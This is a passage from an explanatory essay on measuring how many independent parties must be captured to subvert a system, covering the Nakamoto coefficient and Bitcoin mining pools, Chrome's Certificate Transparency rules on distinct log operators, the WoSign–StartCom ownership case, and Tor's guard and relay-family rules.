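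The lowest score depends on which subsystems are essential, and Srinivasan and Lee took no position on that. Harding, in *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, replied that relying on one program is safer than relying on several, because each extra program gives reviewers more work and makes it more likely that a bug will split the network. Harding added that if Bitcoin Core's developers tried to take control, others could read the code and raise the alarm. Someone who captured those developers would still have to get users to install the altered program, whereas the Ronin thief could take the money as soon as they had five signatures. A coefficient of 1 therefore doesn't measure how much resistance is left after the one entity is captured.

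### Rival measures

Researchers also use three older measures of concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities apply to markets, adds up the squares of the percentage shares, so it runs from near 0 for many tiny entities to 10,000 for a monopoly. Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to guess who will make the next block. It equals −Σ s·log₂(s) bits, where s is each entity's share, and is higher when control is more spread out. The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, runs from 0 when all shares are equal to nearly 1 when one entity has everything.

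The measures can rank the same systems very differently:

| Shares | Nakamoto coefficient | HHI | Entropy | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten entities with 10% each | 6 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 2 | 2,250 | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| Two entities with 50% each | 2 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One with 51%, 49 others with 1% each | 1 | 2,650 | 3.8 | 0.49 |

One entity controls the system in the last row, yet that row has the highest entropy of the four. Milad, Karakostas and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains*, worked out what values the alternative measures can take when one entity has a majority. The HHI must then exceed 2,500, because 50 squared is 2,500. An HHI of 2,500 or less therefore rules out a majority holder, but a higher one doesn't prove there is one, as the two equal halves show. Entropy can still take any value, because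 adding enough tiny participants raises it without limit. The Gini coefficient is at least about 0.5 if there are very many entities, but it can be much lower in a small group. For example, it is only 0.18 if one entity has 51% and two others have 24.5% each.

Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?*, prefer entropy as a general measure because it reflects both the number of entities and how evenly they share control, and it responds to small changes. They object that the Nakamoto coefficient doesn't account for anyone outside the top group. This matters even where control depends on a threshold. Suppose an attack needs more than half the computing power, and two miners have 26% and 25% while 49 others have 1% each. If the second miner refuses to join, the first has to recruit 25 small ones. If the shares are instead 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, the first needs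 only the third. The coefficient is 2 in both cases.

Ovezik and colleagues recommend the Nakamoto coefficient and the HHI for measuring how concentrated block production is, and warn that high entropy can create a false sense of security. For keyholders, the Nakamoto coefficient is the better starting point, because an approval rule has an exact threshold. The HHI has the same weakness as the effective number in the jury calculations. If keyholders in one entity are always compromised together and the entities are compromised independently, 10,000 divided by the HHI equals the effective number. Grouping the nine invented keyholders by country gives an effective number of about 2, even though country P alone can supply five approvals.

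Bitcoin's recent figures show the same gap. *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*, a tracker run by the mining-equipment seller D-Central, gave an HHI of 1,491 for one month in mid-2026. The US guidelines that Ovezik and colleagues cite class a market below 1,500 as unconcentrated, though US authorities have since lowered that threshold to 1,000. In the same month, three entities mined more than half of the blocks.

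### Who counts as one entity?

Those entities are mining pools. A single miner may wait years to win a block, so most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power and shares the rewards. The pool usually also chooses which transactions go into the block. Ovezik and colleagues note that a researcher can count a pool as one entity or count its miners individually, and they count the pool as one.

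Grouping addresses by owner takes work because one person can use many addresses, which work like account numbers, without giving a name. Ovezik and colleagues describe several methods. Pools usually write their names into the blocks they make. If one payment draws on several Bitcoin addresses, the same person probably controls them all. Public lists link other addresses to exchanges and companies, and records of company acquisitions show which pools have a common owner. About two-thirds of the 20 earlier studies in the survey reported no grouping, so they probably made the systems they studied look more decentralized than they were.

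Merging entities can never raise the Nakamoto coefficient, and it always raises the HHI, but it can lower the Gini coefficient, as if control had become more equal. If three entities have 50%, 25% and 25%, the Gini coefficient is 0.17. If the two smaller ones turn out to have the same owner, the shares become 50% and 50% and the Gini coefficient drops to 0.

Hidden ties between mining pools have changed the count for Bitcoin. In *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024), the pseudonymous developer b10c found that several pools were sending their miners almost the same draft blocks as AntPool, which belongs to the mining-machine maker Bitmain. These pools are most likely passing on AntPool's work under their own names. mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* lists ten such pools and notes that many still sign blocks with their own names, so the connection isn't visible on the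 blockchain itself.

The table compares the coefficient before and after merging AntPool with its suspected partners. The 2025 figures come from b10c's *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), and the May 2026 figures from Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison*. The October figures, from a later edition of the same tracker, merge AntPool only with SecPool.

| | Foundry | AntPool | Third-largest pool | Coefficient | AntPool with partners | Coefficient after merging |
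|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 30% | 19% | 14.5% | 3 | over 30% | 2 |
| About May 2026 | 30.8% | 15.1% | 11.9% | 3 | 25.4% | 2 |
| About October 2026 | 26.6% | 21.0% | 16.4% | 3 | 25.2% | 2 |

In October, SecPool made only about 4% of the blocks, but counting it as part of AntPool lowered the coefficient from 3 to 2. That result is uncertain because Hashrate Index covers about a thousand blocks, or one week, and luck affects who wins them. Foundry, AntPool and SecPool together made 51.8%, which is too close to half to rule out a coefficient of 3 by the statistical test that Milad and colleagues propose. The suspected partnerships may also have changed since b10c listed them. Hashrate Index belongs to Luxor, which is one of the pools on the list and so has an interest in the result.

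The survey's method and b10c's also disagree about BTC.com, now called CloverPool. Ovezik and colleagues assign its blocks to BIT Mining, which bought the pool, while b10c lists it among AntPool's suspected partners. If both are right, one company owns the pool and another chooses what goes into its blocks. Someone would then need control of AntPool to censor payments in those blocks, but control of BIT Mining to take the pool's profits.

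Pools have less power over their miners than these shares suggest. Many independent businesses own the machines and can move them to another pool, as *Five Pools Dominate Bitcoin Mining. Who Decides Whether Your Payment Gets Through?* (In Bitcoin We Trust) points out. A pool that attacked the network might lose its miners within hours if they noticed.

For Ethereum, counting keys would be nearly meaningless. The network had about a million validators in early 2025, so more than 300,000 of them would have had to cooperate to control a third of the stake. *A Detailed Comparative Analysis of Blockchain Consensus Mechanisms* (2025) cites an estimate of 2 to 3 entities, which makes sense only if it counts the companies and services behind the validators. The largest, Lido, had roughly a quarter of the stake in 2025. It spreads the coins among dozens of separate operators, who hold the signing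 keys, so a thief would have to break into them one by one. But Lido's governing members choose the operators and could replace them. Whether Lido counts as one entity or several dozen therefore depends on the method of capture.

### Counting across different ties

*Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) criticises the Nakamoto coefficient and similar measures for recording what participants hold but not the dependencies between them. It proposes drawing the system as a network and counting its separate centres under a stated relationship, such as ownership or authority.

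Merging pools answers part of the criticism, but it works only if every member belongs to exactly one entity. A keyholder has an employer, a funder and a government at the same time, so grouping keyholders by any one of these hides the ties they have through the others.

In the invented group, firm X employs K1 to K3 and firm Y employs K4 and K5. Funder F pays K5 to K8, and K1 to K6 are under country P's law. The table gives the smallest number of entities that can supply enough approvals, first using one kind of tie at a time (employment, funding or law) and then using any mixture.

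| Counting by | Five approvals | Seven approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 7 |
| Employer | 2 (X and Y) | 4 (X, Y and two others) |
| Funder | 2 (F and one other) | 4 (F and three others) |
| Country | 1 (P) | 2 (P and either Q or R) |
| Any mixture | 1 (P) | 2 (X and F, or P and one more keyholder) |

Suppose the three governments all support the scheme, and its designers worry only about private capturers. A 7-of-9 rule then seems to require capturing four firms or four funders. But X has three keyholders and F has four different ones, so together they can supply all seven approvals. No other pair can do so without P. If K1 to K6 lived in six different countries, counting by country would give six and counting by any single kind of tie would give at least four, but X and F would still be enough.

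Measuring one tie at a time therefore overstates a group's protection. The right count is the smallest set of capturers, of any kind, whose keyholders together reach the threshold. This is an extension proposed here, and neither Srinivasan and Lee nor the survey by Ovezik and colleagues defines it. In symbols, let R(c) be the set of keyholders that capturer c can reach. The count is

the smallest number of capturers c₁, …, cₖ for which R(c₁) ∪ … ∪ R(cₖ) contains at least m keyholders

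The symbol ∪ means each keyholder counts only once. Firm Y has two keyholders and funder F has four, but K5 is in both groups, so together they supply five approvals.

Mathematicians call this a coverage problem, and it is harder than the original calculation. Taking the largest entity first always gives the right answer when nobody belongs to two entities, but it may not when entities overlap. Suppose six keyholders must all approve. One firm employs keyholders 1 to 4, a funder pays 1, 2 and 5, and a government can compel 3, 4 and 6. Starting with the firm, the largest entity, leads to a set of three capturers, but the funder and the government are enough without it. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the smallest set in very large groups. This hardly matters with nine keyholders. The invented group has 24 possible capturers, counting every person, employer, funder and country,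 so there are only 276 pairs to check.

Adding a newly discovered tie to the list can lower this count but never raise it, because every set that worked before still works. The count is therefore an upper bound on the group's protection, and the true number may be 1 if the group shares a supplier that nobody has recorded. At Bybit, three signers had separate keys, but a table of their employers and funders would not have included the web page they all used.

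The number of capturers needed to block a run has to be counted separately. Under the 7-of-9 rule, any three refusals stop a run, so firm X, funder F or country P could each block one alone. Raising the threshold from five to seven keeps the number of private capturers needed for a wrongful approval at two (X and Y before, X and F after), but lowers the number needed to block from two to one.

### What the smallest set costs

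The Nakamoto coefficient treats every capturer as equally hard to win over. Harding made a similar objection in 2017, writing that the measure overlooks a minority of miners willing to pay for an attack. According to b10c, a pool with 40% of the computing power has about an even chance of outpacing all the others for six blocks. Keyholders differ from miners because four approvals can't authorize anything when five are required. But the fifth approval can be much harder to get in some cases than in others.

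The remedy is to give each capturer a price and look for the cheapest set that reaches the threshold. Suppose that winning over one keyholder directly costs $10 million, firm Y costs $12 million, funder F costs $15 million and firm X costs $25 million, and that nobody can buy the government of P. The total then depends on who is trying:

| Capturer | Cheapest way to five approvals | Cheapest way to seven approvals |
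|---|---|---|
| An outsider | $25 million (F and one keyholder) | $40 million (X and F) |
| The owner of firm X | $12 million (Y) | $15 million (F) |
| The head of funder F | $10 million (one keyholder) | $25 million (X) |
| The government of P | Nothing | $10 million (one keyholder) |

Raising the threshold from five to seven costs an outsider another $15 million but the owner of firm X only $3 million. A single price for the whole group would hide that difference.

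The smallest set is also not always the cheapest to buy. If each keyholder accepted $3 million, an outsider could buy seven of them for $21 million, a little over half the price of X and F. But a realistic price would have to account for the chance that one of the seven reports the offer.

The cost of an attack is easier to estimate for Bitcoin than for a group of keyholders, because machines and electricity have market prices. In 2025, Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, estimated that a week-long majority attack would cost roughly $6 billion, and *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) adapts his calculation. Nobody publishes what it would cost to make a foundation threaten its grantees. A designer can still compare rough guesses and test whether the cheapest set stays the same when they double or halve. In the example, if the price of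 firm X doubled, the outsider's cheapest way to get seven approvals would be F and three keyholders, at $45 million. If the price of F doubled instead, X and F would still be cheapest, at $55 million. Protecting F well enough to double its price therefore adds $15 million to the outsider's cost, while doing the same for X adds only $5 million.

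## How do web browsers decide that two log operators are distinct?

Google's Chrome browser has to decide whether log operators are distinct whenever someone opens a secure website, because it accepts the site's certificate only with signed receipts from at least two distinct organisations that keep public records of certificates. Researchers who count mining pools make a similar choice about which pools to merge, but a bad choice only gives them a misleading number. Google tried one definition of "distinct", dropped it, and years later settled on one that a browser can check.

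### Certificates, logs and receipts

A web certificate is a signed file that ties a website's name to a public key, so that a browser can tell a bank from someone impersonating it. Companies called certificate authorities issue the files, and each browser maker decides which authorities to trust. Almost any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any website, so one corrupt or careless authority can endanger every site. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and made false certificates for Google's sites. Somebody used one to spy on about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran.

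Google's engineers then designed Certificate Transparency to make false certificates publicly visible. It uses logs, which are public lists of certificates that can only grow. The logs' mathematical structure lets outsiders detect whether an operator has removed or altered an entry, and website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to several logs, and each returns a signed receipt. The authority normally embeds the receipts in the certificate, and the browser checks their signatures.

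The web-security company Hardenize (2021) points out that a receipt is only a promise to publish, so a dishonest authority and two dishonest log operators could make a certificate in the bank's name that browsers accept and the bank never sees. If the authority also ran one of the logs, two companies would be enough. Hardenize adds that a government might compel all the companies involved if they were in the same country, and that most logs at the time ran the same code, so one serious flaw could have compromised several.

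A certificate authority needs the help of two log operators to hide a certificate, and it chooses which two to ask, so every new operator that Chrome accepts gives a dishonest authority another possible accomplice. In the same way, each extra keyholder gives a thief another target under a 2-of-9 rule, although log operators don't judge certificates the way keyholders judge a training run.

### The argument of May 2015

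Chrome's first rules covered only certificates whose issuer had also checked the owner's legal identity. They required receipts from independent logs, and a log counted as independent only if it shared no infrastructure or administrative access with the certificate's other logs. Google put off enforcing this until July 2015 and in the meantime required one receipt from a log that Google ran.

On 1 May 2015 Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, suggested dropping the independence requirement for good and keeping the Google log (Sleevi 2015, *Proposed May 2015 CT Policy Update*). He said the definition of independence left too much open, because nobody could say whether two logs were independent if they shared a cloud host, an internet provider, a legal jurisdiction or a hardware maker.

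Three receipts from Google would have satisfied Sleevi's draft. Jeremy Rowley, another participant, objected that a government could then hide a certificate by pressuring Google alone. Sleevi replied that he had worded the draft badly and had meant one Google log and one log from somebody else. He listed four dangers that independence had addressed: a government could coerce an operator, operators could collude, an intruder could compromise an authority and its logs together, or a log could collapse. Any of the first three could hide a false certificate, while a collapse could make honest websites stop working.

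Sigbjørn Vik of Opera, a browser built on Chrome's code, was the main critic. He wanted at least one log that the issuing authority did not run, and at least one under a different government from the authority's, so that no single government could force an authority and a log to work together in secret. He suggested that authorities and logs declare every country from which someone could access their private keys, and that auditors check the authorities' declarations.

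Sleevi asked how anyone would apply this. Some authorities keep copies of their keys in several countries, and extradition treaties and EU membership let one country's legal demands take effect in another. Company ties were no easier to assess. Two logs might have the same board of directors behind separate holding companies, or the spouses of one log's owners might run the other. "Would you even know?" he asked. He added that an operator can't produce evidence that it has no financial relationship with another, and can only suppress evidence that it does.

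Ben Laurie, a Google engineer who helped design Certificate Transparency, asked which countries he should list for a log on Amazon's cloud. Vik answered that he should list any country where someone with access to the key might be. Laurie then asked about the governments that could coerce Amazon. He thought the only sure way to know that two logs have different operators is to run one of them and know that you don't run the other. This was the reasoning behind "one Google, one not Google", though Vik observed that it reassured only people inside Google.

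Sleevi and Laurie showed that Vik's test would have hard cases, but a country rule could still have excluded the plain ones and left the hard ones to judgement. Vik had offered a workable approximation, which was to ask whether a demand would have to pass through an independent court in another country. If an American authority gets both receipts from American companies, the answer is clearly no, regardless of treaties or cloud contracts.

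Laurie's stronger argument was that anyone can check whether a log has published what it promised, so users need not trust the operators, whether or not they are independent. But Vik had already described how such checks fail when a surveillance team controls every connection of one target. The team would show the false certificate only to the target. Sleevi accepted that the system can't protect someone so isolated, but thought an attacker with those resources would find an easier method, such as breaking into the target's computer.

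They also disagreed about Google's power. Vik warned that if every certificate needed a receipt from Google, a Google log that failed to accept Russian connections for a weekend would stop Russian authorities from issuing usable certificates. Sleevi answered that anyone who uses Chrome's code already depends on Google, which could hide something in that code just as easily. Neither persuaded the other, and on 28 May Google adopted the rule requiring receipts from one Google log and one non-Google log. It later refused to exempt about 1,000 certificates issued by Comodo, a certificate authority that had kept using receipts from two Google logs until early August.

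According to *Security Research*, a discussion on the forum of the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, Vik's bottleneck occurred on 30 November 2018, when a failure of Google's logs stopped Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates.

### Two names on a list

Google stopped requiring a receipt from one of its own logs for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, announced that receipts must instead come from at least two distinct log operators. According to Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs two embedded receipts from different logs and one valid for longer needs three, but two operators are enough in both cases.

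The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body in which authorities and browser makers set common rules, has limited the lifetime of new certificates to 200 days since March 2026 and will cut the limit to 100 days in March 2027. Unless Google changes its table, every new certificate will then need only two receipts.

Chrome treats two log operators as distinct if they have separate entries in a list that Google publishes. In the code published by Chromium (2014), the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser records the operator's name for the first receipt and looks for a different name among the others. Because the browser only compares names, Google decides which operators are distinct when it adds names to the list.

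Google relies mainly on operators' own word that they are distinct. Under its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, an organisation that applies to run a log is asserting that it is "organizationally independent" of all existing operators. It must tell Google as soon as possible if that changes, and Google can remove any log at any time for any reason. The System Transparency blog notes that independence could also mean being in different countries or using different infrastructure providers. The policy requires neither, so the cloud hosts and jurisdictions that troubled Sleevi no longer affect whether operators count as distinct, nor does the foreign government that Vik wanted.

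An October 2025 presentation by the Chrome team, on transparency.dev, names Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys, Google, IPng Networks and Let's Encrypt as log operators. Sectigo and TrustAsia also ran logs that Chrome accepted at about that time.

| Country | Operators |
|---|---|
| United States | Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt |
| Switzerland | IPng Networks |
| China | TrustAsia |
| Hard to assign | Sectigo (American headquarters, but a British company issues its certificates), Geomys (a small firm with an Italian founder) |

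Four of the eight operators are American, so six of the 28 possible pairs are entirely American. A dishonest authority can choose its pair, so it needs only one of these. If the United States could compel an authority and two of the American operators, it could meet Chrome's rule without help from another country. Sleevi's hard cases are also real, but they affect only two of the eight operators.

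If a log is sold, Chrome credits each receipt to whoever ran the log on the date in the receipt, so that the sale doesn't break existing certificates. But the log's operator writes that date. A dishonest buyer could backdate new receipts to before the sale, and Chrome would count them as the seller's, even if the certificate's other receipt came from another log run by the buyer.

### Checking receipts afterwards

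Google could stop requiring a receipt from one of its own logs because it had found another way to catch logs that break their promise to include a certificate. The requirement had given Google its own copy of every certificate. Since March 2021, Chrome has instead audited receipts, according to *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022). Chrome samples the receipts it receives in ordinary browsing, and Google checks whether the logs contain the corresponding certificates. This can expose a hidden certificate that is in use, even if both log operators are lying.

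According to Hardenize, browsers don't query the logs directly because the logs can't handle that much traffic and because a query about a certificate reveals which website the user has visited. Google's servers therefore act as intermediaries, and auditing began only with users who already shared data with Google. Google's engineers also designed a more private version, in which the browser sends only the first part of a receipt's digital fingerprint and gets back all known fingerprints that start the same way.

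Audits work best against large attacks. If Chrome audited one connection in 10,000 (a rate invented for illustration), a false certificate used on 300,000 connections, one for each of DigiNotar's victims, would be audited about 30 times. One used on 100 of a single victim's connections would have only a 1% chance of being audited, and an attacker who controlled the victim's network could block the report. Such an attacker might also avoid needing receipts by blocking Chrome's updates for 70 days. Chrome stops requiring receipts when it has had no fresh list of logs for that long, so that an outdated browser doesn't reject good websites.

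Auditing has changed the purpose of requiring two operators. O'Brien justifies keeping the requirement on the grounds that something could go wrong across one operator's logs, or an operator could quit. Both are forms of blocking, for which separate organisations are a sensible measure. Collusion and coercion depend on hidden ties and common governments, which the list of names doesn't record, and Chrome now relies on audits for those risks.

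Google is still central. Ristić says that its logs are no longer a single point of failure "at least in theory", but that the system needs more operators. Google also decides which logs Chrome accepts, writes the browser's code and runs the audits. Apple keeps its own list of approved logs for its devices, which gives some protection against a bad decision by Google. According to SecurityBrief, Google plans to begin the public launch of a new, quantum-resistant kind of certificate with operators that had a usable log in Chrome before 1 February 2026. Their track record is a good reason to choose them, but any tie among them would carry over to the new system.

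### Shared software

Two honest operators in different countries can still fail together if they run the same program. A new type of log led Google to briefly adopt a rule about this. According to Let's Encrypt (2025), the new logs can keep their data as plain files in cloud storage, which costs much less than the databases behind older logs. The new logs also add a certificate before returning a receipt, whereas older logs return the receipt first and sometimes miss the deadline for adding the certificate.

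The new programs had never handled as much load as the old ones. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025) announced that Chrome would accept the new logs from March 2025, provided that at least one receipt came from an older log. If a bug took down all the new logs at once, certificates would still have a working receipt. The condition also gave people who monitor logs time to learn to read the new kind.

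In November 2025, DeBlasio proposed ending the condition (*Discussion*, 2025). By then, three operators ran approved logs of the new type, using two programs between them, so at least two operators must have shared a program. He wrote that mid-March 2026 was the earliest authorities could safely do without older logs.

The condition has probably ended. The June 2026 version of Google's policy no longer contains it, although both lists of requirements end in a stray "and" where it seems to have been. Chromium's code still has a switch for it, which another part of the program sets. Let's Encrypt had already announced in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* that its older logs would close after February 2026. If the condition is gone, a certificate can again rely on two operators who run identical software. Google dropped the rule once the new programs seemed reliable, but a reliable program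 can still have a security flaw, which would affect every operator that uses it.

### WoSign and StartCom

Organisations sometimes lie about being independent. In 2016 Gervase Markham of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, followed up reports that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, and StartCom, an Israeli one, had become one business. *WoSign’s Ownership of StartCom* (Markham, 2016) sets out what he found in public company registers.

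Two companies named StartCom CA Ltd were formed in August 2015, one in Hong Kong and the other in Britain. Around 1 November, the 15 shareholders of the Israeli company transferred all their shares to the British one. The Hong Kong company owned the British one, and WoSign appeared to own all 10,000 shares of the Hong Kong company. Richard Wang, WoSign's chief executive, was the sole director of the Israeli and Hong Kong companies and one of two directors of the British one. All of these records were publicly available, some for a small fee.

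Mozilla requires authorities to report a change of ownership, and neither company did. When Mozilla asked in February 2016, Wang wrote that StartCom's legal ownership had not changed and called the British company "one of the shareholder" of the Israeli one. In September he still described WoSign and StartCom as independent companies. StartCom threatened legal action against a former employee who tried to draw attention to the matter. After Markham published his findings, Wang replied that the transaction was not yet complete.

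Meanwhile, after the purchase, WoSign and StartCom both voted on seven ballots in the CA/Browser Forum, whose bylaws allow only one vote to companies under common control. Symantec, Verisign and Thawte, which had one owner, shared a vote in the normal way. Neither WoSign's nor StartCom's vote changed a result, but the two companies also supplied both endorsements for one proposal while under the same owner. The Forum requires two endorsers so that a proposal has some support beyond its author.

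Both companies also ran Certificate Transparency logs. When Chrome required a receipt from a Google log, it would have rejected a certificate with receipts only from these two companies' logs. Under the present rule, Chrome would accept that certificate if Google had listed the companies as separate operators. Unless Google checked the company registers itself, it would have had only the companies' word that they were separate.

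Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) describes backdating, not the secret purchase, as the most serious finding behind the punishment. Authorities had to stop issuing certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated algorithm, by 1 January 2016, and WoSign put earlier dates on certificates to get around the deadline. In the 2015 debate, Vik had suggested refusing receipts dated much later than the certificate, which would have made backdating impossible, but Laurie replied, "Who cares if a certificate is backdated?"

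Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla set 21 October 2016 as the date after which Firefox would reject new certificates from WoSign or StartCom. On 31 October, Whalley (2016) announced in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* that Google's Chrome would stop trusting both companies. Mozilla then planned to remove their remaining entries with Firefox 58 in January 2018, according to *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017). StartCom stopped issuing certificates at about that time.

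SecurityWeek reported that Mozilla also stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had missed several of WoSign's violations. The registers were more useful, but they revealed this tie only because it was one of ownership. They would not have shown a loan, a private contract or a marriage between two directors.

### Independence in kilometres

The CA/Browser Forum has since adopted a rule that defines separateness by something anyone can measure. The rule applies when a certificate authority checks, before issuing a certificate, that the applicant controls the website. For example, the authority may ask the applicant to put a certain file on the site, which the authority then fetches over the internet. An attacker who diverts traffic between the authority and the site can answer in the site's place. In February 2022, thieves did this to a server that supplied code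 to KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. They got a valid certificate for the server's name, sent users altered code and stole about $1.9 million.

Diverted traffic often affects only part of the internet, so a check from elsewhere may still reach the real site. Let's Encrypt began checking from several places in 2020, and in 2024 the Forum voted to require all authorities to do so. Under the Forum's rule, two locations count as distinct if they are at least 500 km apart in a straight line, so New York and Washington are too close.

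| From | Remote locations required | How many may disagree | Regions required |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 2 | 1 | No rule |
| March 2026 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| June 2026 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| December 2026 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

These remote locations are in addition to the authority's main one, which must always confirm the applicant's control. The remote locations that confirm it must fall in at least two regions. The regions are the territories of the five organisations that hand out internet addresses, which roughly cover North America, Latin America, Europe with the Middle East, Africa, and Asia with the Pacific. With four remote locations, an attacker has to deceive the main one and at least three of the four, in at least two regions. If two of the four fail or disagree, an honest applicant is blocked.

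This comes close to the objective test that Sleevi had asked for in 2015. An auditor can measure 500 km on a map but can't use one to find out whether two companies have the same backers. The region requirement also provides something like Vik's second government, because places in different regions are nearly always in different countries. One exception is Guam, a US territory in the Asia-Pacific region.

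The distance requirement protects against local diversion of traffic but does little against other dangers. An authority can rent all its locations from one cloud company, whose staff or government could interfere with every check at once. Routers also prefer the most specific route they have, so an attacker who announces a route for a smaller block of addresses than the site's own can draw in traffic from every continent, unless network operators filter out the false route. And someone who steals the password to the account that controls the website's name can make every location see the same false answer.

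## How does Tor keep one party from controlling a whole path?

Chrome needs receipts from two log operators with different names. Tor, the network that conceals who is visiting a website, has a harder version of the problem because it has to choose three computers that don't belong to one party from several thousand run by volunteers, many of them anonymous.

The Tor program on the user's computer wraps each message in three layers of encryption and sends it through three computers called relays, each of which removes one layer. The entry relay, or guard, can identify the user's internet address but not the website the user is visiting. The exit relay can identify the website but not the user, and the middle relay can identify only the relays on either side of it.

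A party that runs both the guard and the exit can link the user to the website without breaking any encryption. If the guard receives a burst of data and then, after a pause, a longer burst, and a moment later the exit sends the same pattern to a news site, both patterns very probably belong to one connection. Researchers call this traffic correlation. The middle relay does little to stop it, so the three relays resemble a group of three keyholders in which two particular members can act without the third.

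### Why clients keep the same guard

Clients choose relays roughly in proportion to their bandwidth, so a party's chance of being chosen depends more on its share of the traffic than on how many relays it has. A party that handles a share g of entry traffic and a share e of exit traffic controls both ends of a random path with a probability of about g × e. With 10% of entry traffic and 5% of exit traffic, it controls both ends of about 0.5% of paths, or one in 200.

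That is a small risk for one path, but a client usually starts a new path every ten minutes or so. If it chose all its relays afresh each time, the chance of at least one exposed path among k paths would be

1 − (1 − g·e)ᵏ

If a client picked new relays for every path and one path in 200 was exposed, its user would have a 99.3% chance of at least one exposed path after a thousand. Tor Project's *Tor Guard Specification* gives this as the reason clients keep the same entry relay, called a guard. With a fixed guard, nine users in ten never use the hostile party's entry relays and have no exposed paths, while the tenth has one path in 20 exposed. The average is still one path in 200, but if a single exposed visit could ruin a user, a 10% risk is much better than near certainty. Drawing keyholders at random for every training run would recreate the problem, because a capturer who held a few members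 of the pool would get a new chance each time.

Clients eventually replace their guards because long-running guards would otherwise collect more and more users and become overloaded, as Tor Project's *better guard rotation parameters* (2011) explains. At that time, each client had three guards and replaced each one after 30 to 60 days. *One Fast Guard for Life (or 9 months)*, by Dingledine, Hopper and colleagues, proposed a single guard for nine months. Tor Project's *Appendices* suggests settings closer to that, with one guard in ordinary use for about four months. Under these settings, a party with 10% of entry traffic would have about a 27% chance of becoming a given user's guard at some point in a year, compared with about 92% under the 2011 settings.

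### Address blocks and families

According to the Tor Project's *Path selection and constraints*, the client picks the exit first, then the guard, then the middle relay. It doesn't put two relays from the same block of internet addresses in one path. An IPv4 block is the 65,536 addresses that begin with the same two numbers, such as 50.7. This stops someone who rents machines with neighboring addresses from one hosting company from having two of them in the same path, but they can get around the rule by renting from a second company.

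The client also avoids building a path with two relays from the same family, which is a group that their operator has declared. Since 2004 operators have declared families by listing every relay in the settings of all the others, and two relays count as family only if each lists the other. If one-sided listings counted, a hostile exit could list every honest relay as family, and a client that picked that exit would have to fill the rest of the path with the attacker's own relays.

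The total number of entries in mutual lists grows with the square of the family's size. The largest family in 2020 had about 270 relays and needed about 72,600 entries. *Happy Families* (nickm, 2025) reports that by May 2025, family lists took up about 85% of the relay summaries that clients download. Tor Project's *Upcoming Stabilization of Tor 0.4.9.x* adds that large operators had to split their lists because of a size limit. Relays in different parts of a split list no longer counted as relatives, so even an operator who followed the instructions could end up at both ends of a path.

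Proposal 321, *Better performance and usability for the MyFamily option (v2)* (Mathewson, 2020), replaces the lists with certificates. Each family has a secret key, which the operator uses to sign a certificate for every relay in the family. Clients treat relays with certificates from the same key as one family, so 270 relays need only 270 certificates. Each relay must also publish its certificate under its own signature, so nobody can add a relay to a family without the consent of the relay's operator.

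The switch from lists to certificates took most of 2026. Tor Project's *Tor 0.4.9.5 stable* (2026) introduced certificates in a stable version on 12 February. The nine directory authorities, servers run mostly by trusted volunteers, vote on the official list of relays. They also had to upgrade, and the new format needed the support of seven of them (*Happy Families migration status dashboard*, 2026). By 5 March the authorities had "done their part", according to nusenu (2026), a pseudonymous researcher who maintains a tool for managing relays. In June, after the last version that relied on the old lists had lost support, nusenu announced in *relayor v26.2.0 is released* (2026) that the tool would no longer create them.

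James (2026) reported in *Security Release 0.4.9.12* that in September the authorities stopped accepting relays that published an obsolete kind of key, which put pressure on operators to upgrade. *tor daemon* (2026), a digest of release notes, records that the Tor Browser of 10 November included the latest version of the software. Up-to-date relays and browsers could therefore use family certificates by late 2026, but that doesn't show how many families have them, because an operator still has to create a family key after upgrading. People who use Tor through another app may also have an old client that supports only the lists.

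### Operators who declare nothing

Certificates make it easier to declare a relay family honestly, but Mathewson notes that declaring one remains voluntary. If a hostile operator leaves out the declaration and rents machines in two address blocks, neither the family rule nor the address-block rule will keep its relays out of the same path. Chrome similarly relies on log operators' own word that they are independent.

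The family rule still protects users from operators who mean well. Such an operator might keep careless logs, or a hacker or a court might later gain access to its relays, but the rule ensures that those relays together didn't see both ends of a path. It also gives the Tor Project a reason to question a group that looks connected but has no declaration. gk (2022), in *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network*, explains that an undeclared group may just have the wrong settings, so staff first try to contact the operator. If that fails, they can recommend removing the relays, but a majority of the directory authorities must agree. With nine authorities, this is a 5-of-9 rule.

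### KAX17

A group that nusenu named KAX17 ran hundreds of relays for years without declaring them as a family. According to The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays*, it had been active since at least 2017 and at its peak had more than 900 relays in a network of 9,000 to 10,000. The relays were spread across data centres around the world and more than 50 separately run networks. Cybrika's *does kax17 carry out de anonymization* (2021), a rough repost of nusenu's report, gives KAX17's shares on one day.

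| Position | Highest share | 8 September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 16% | 10.3% |
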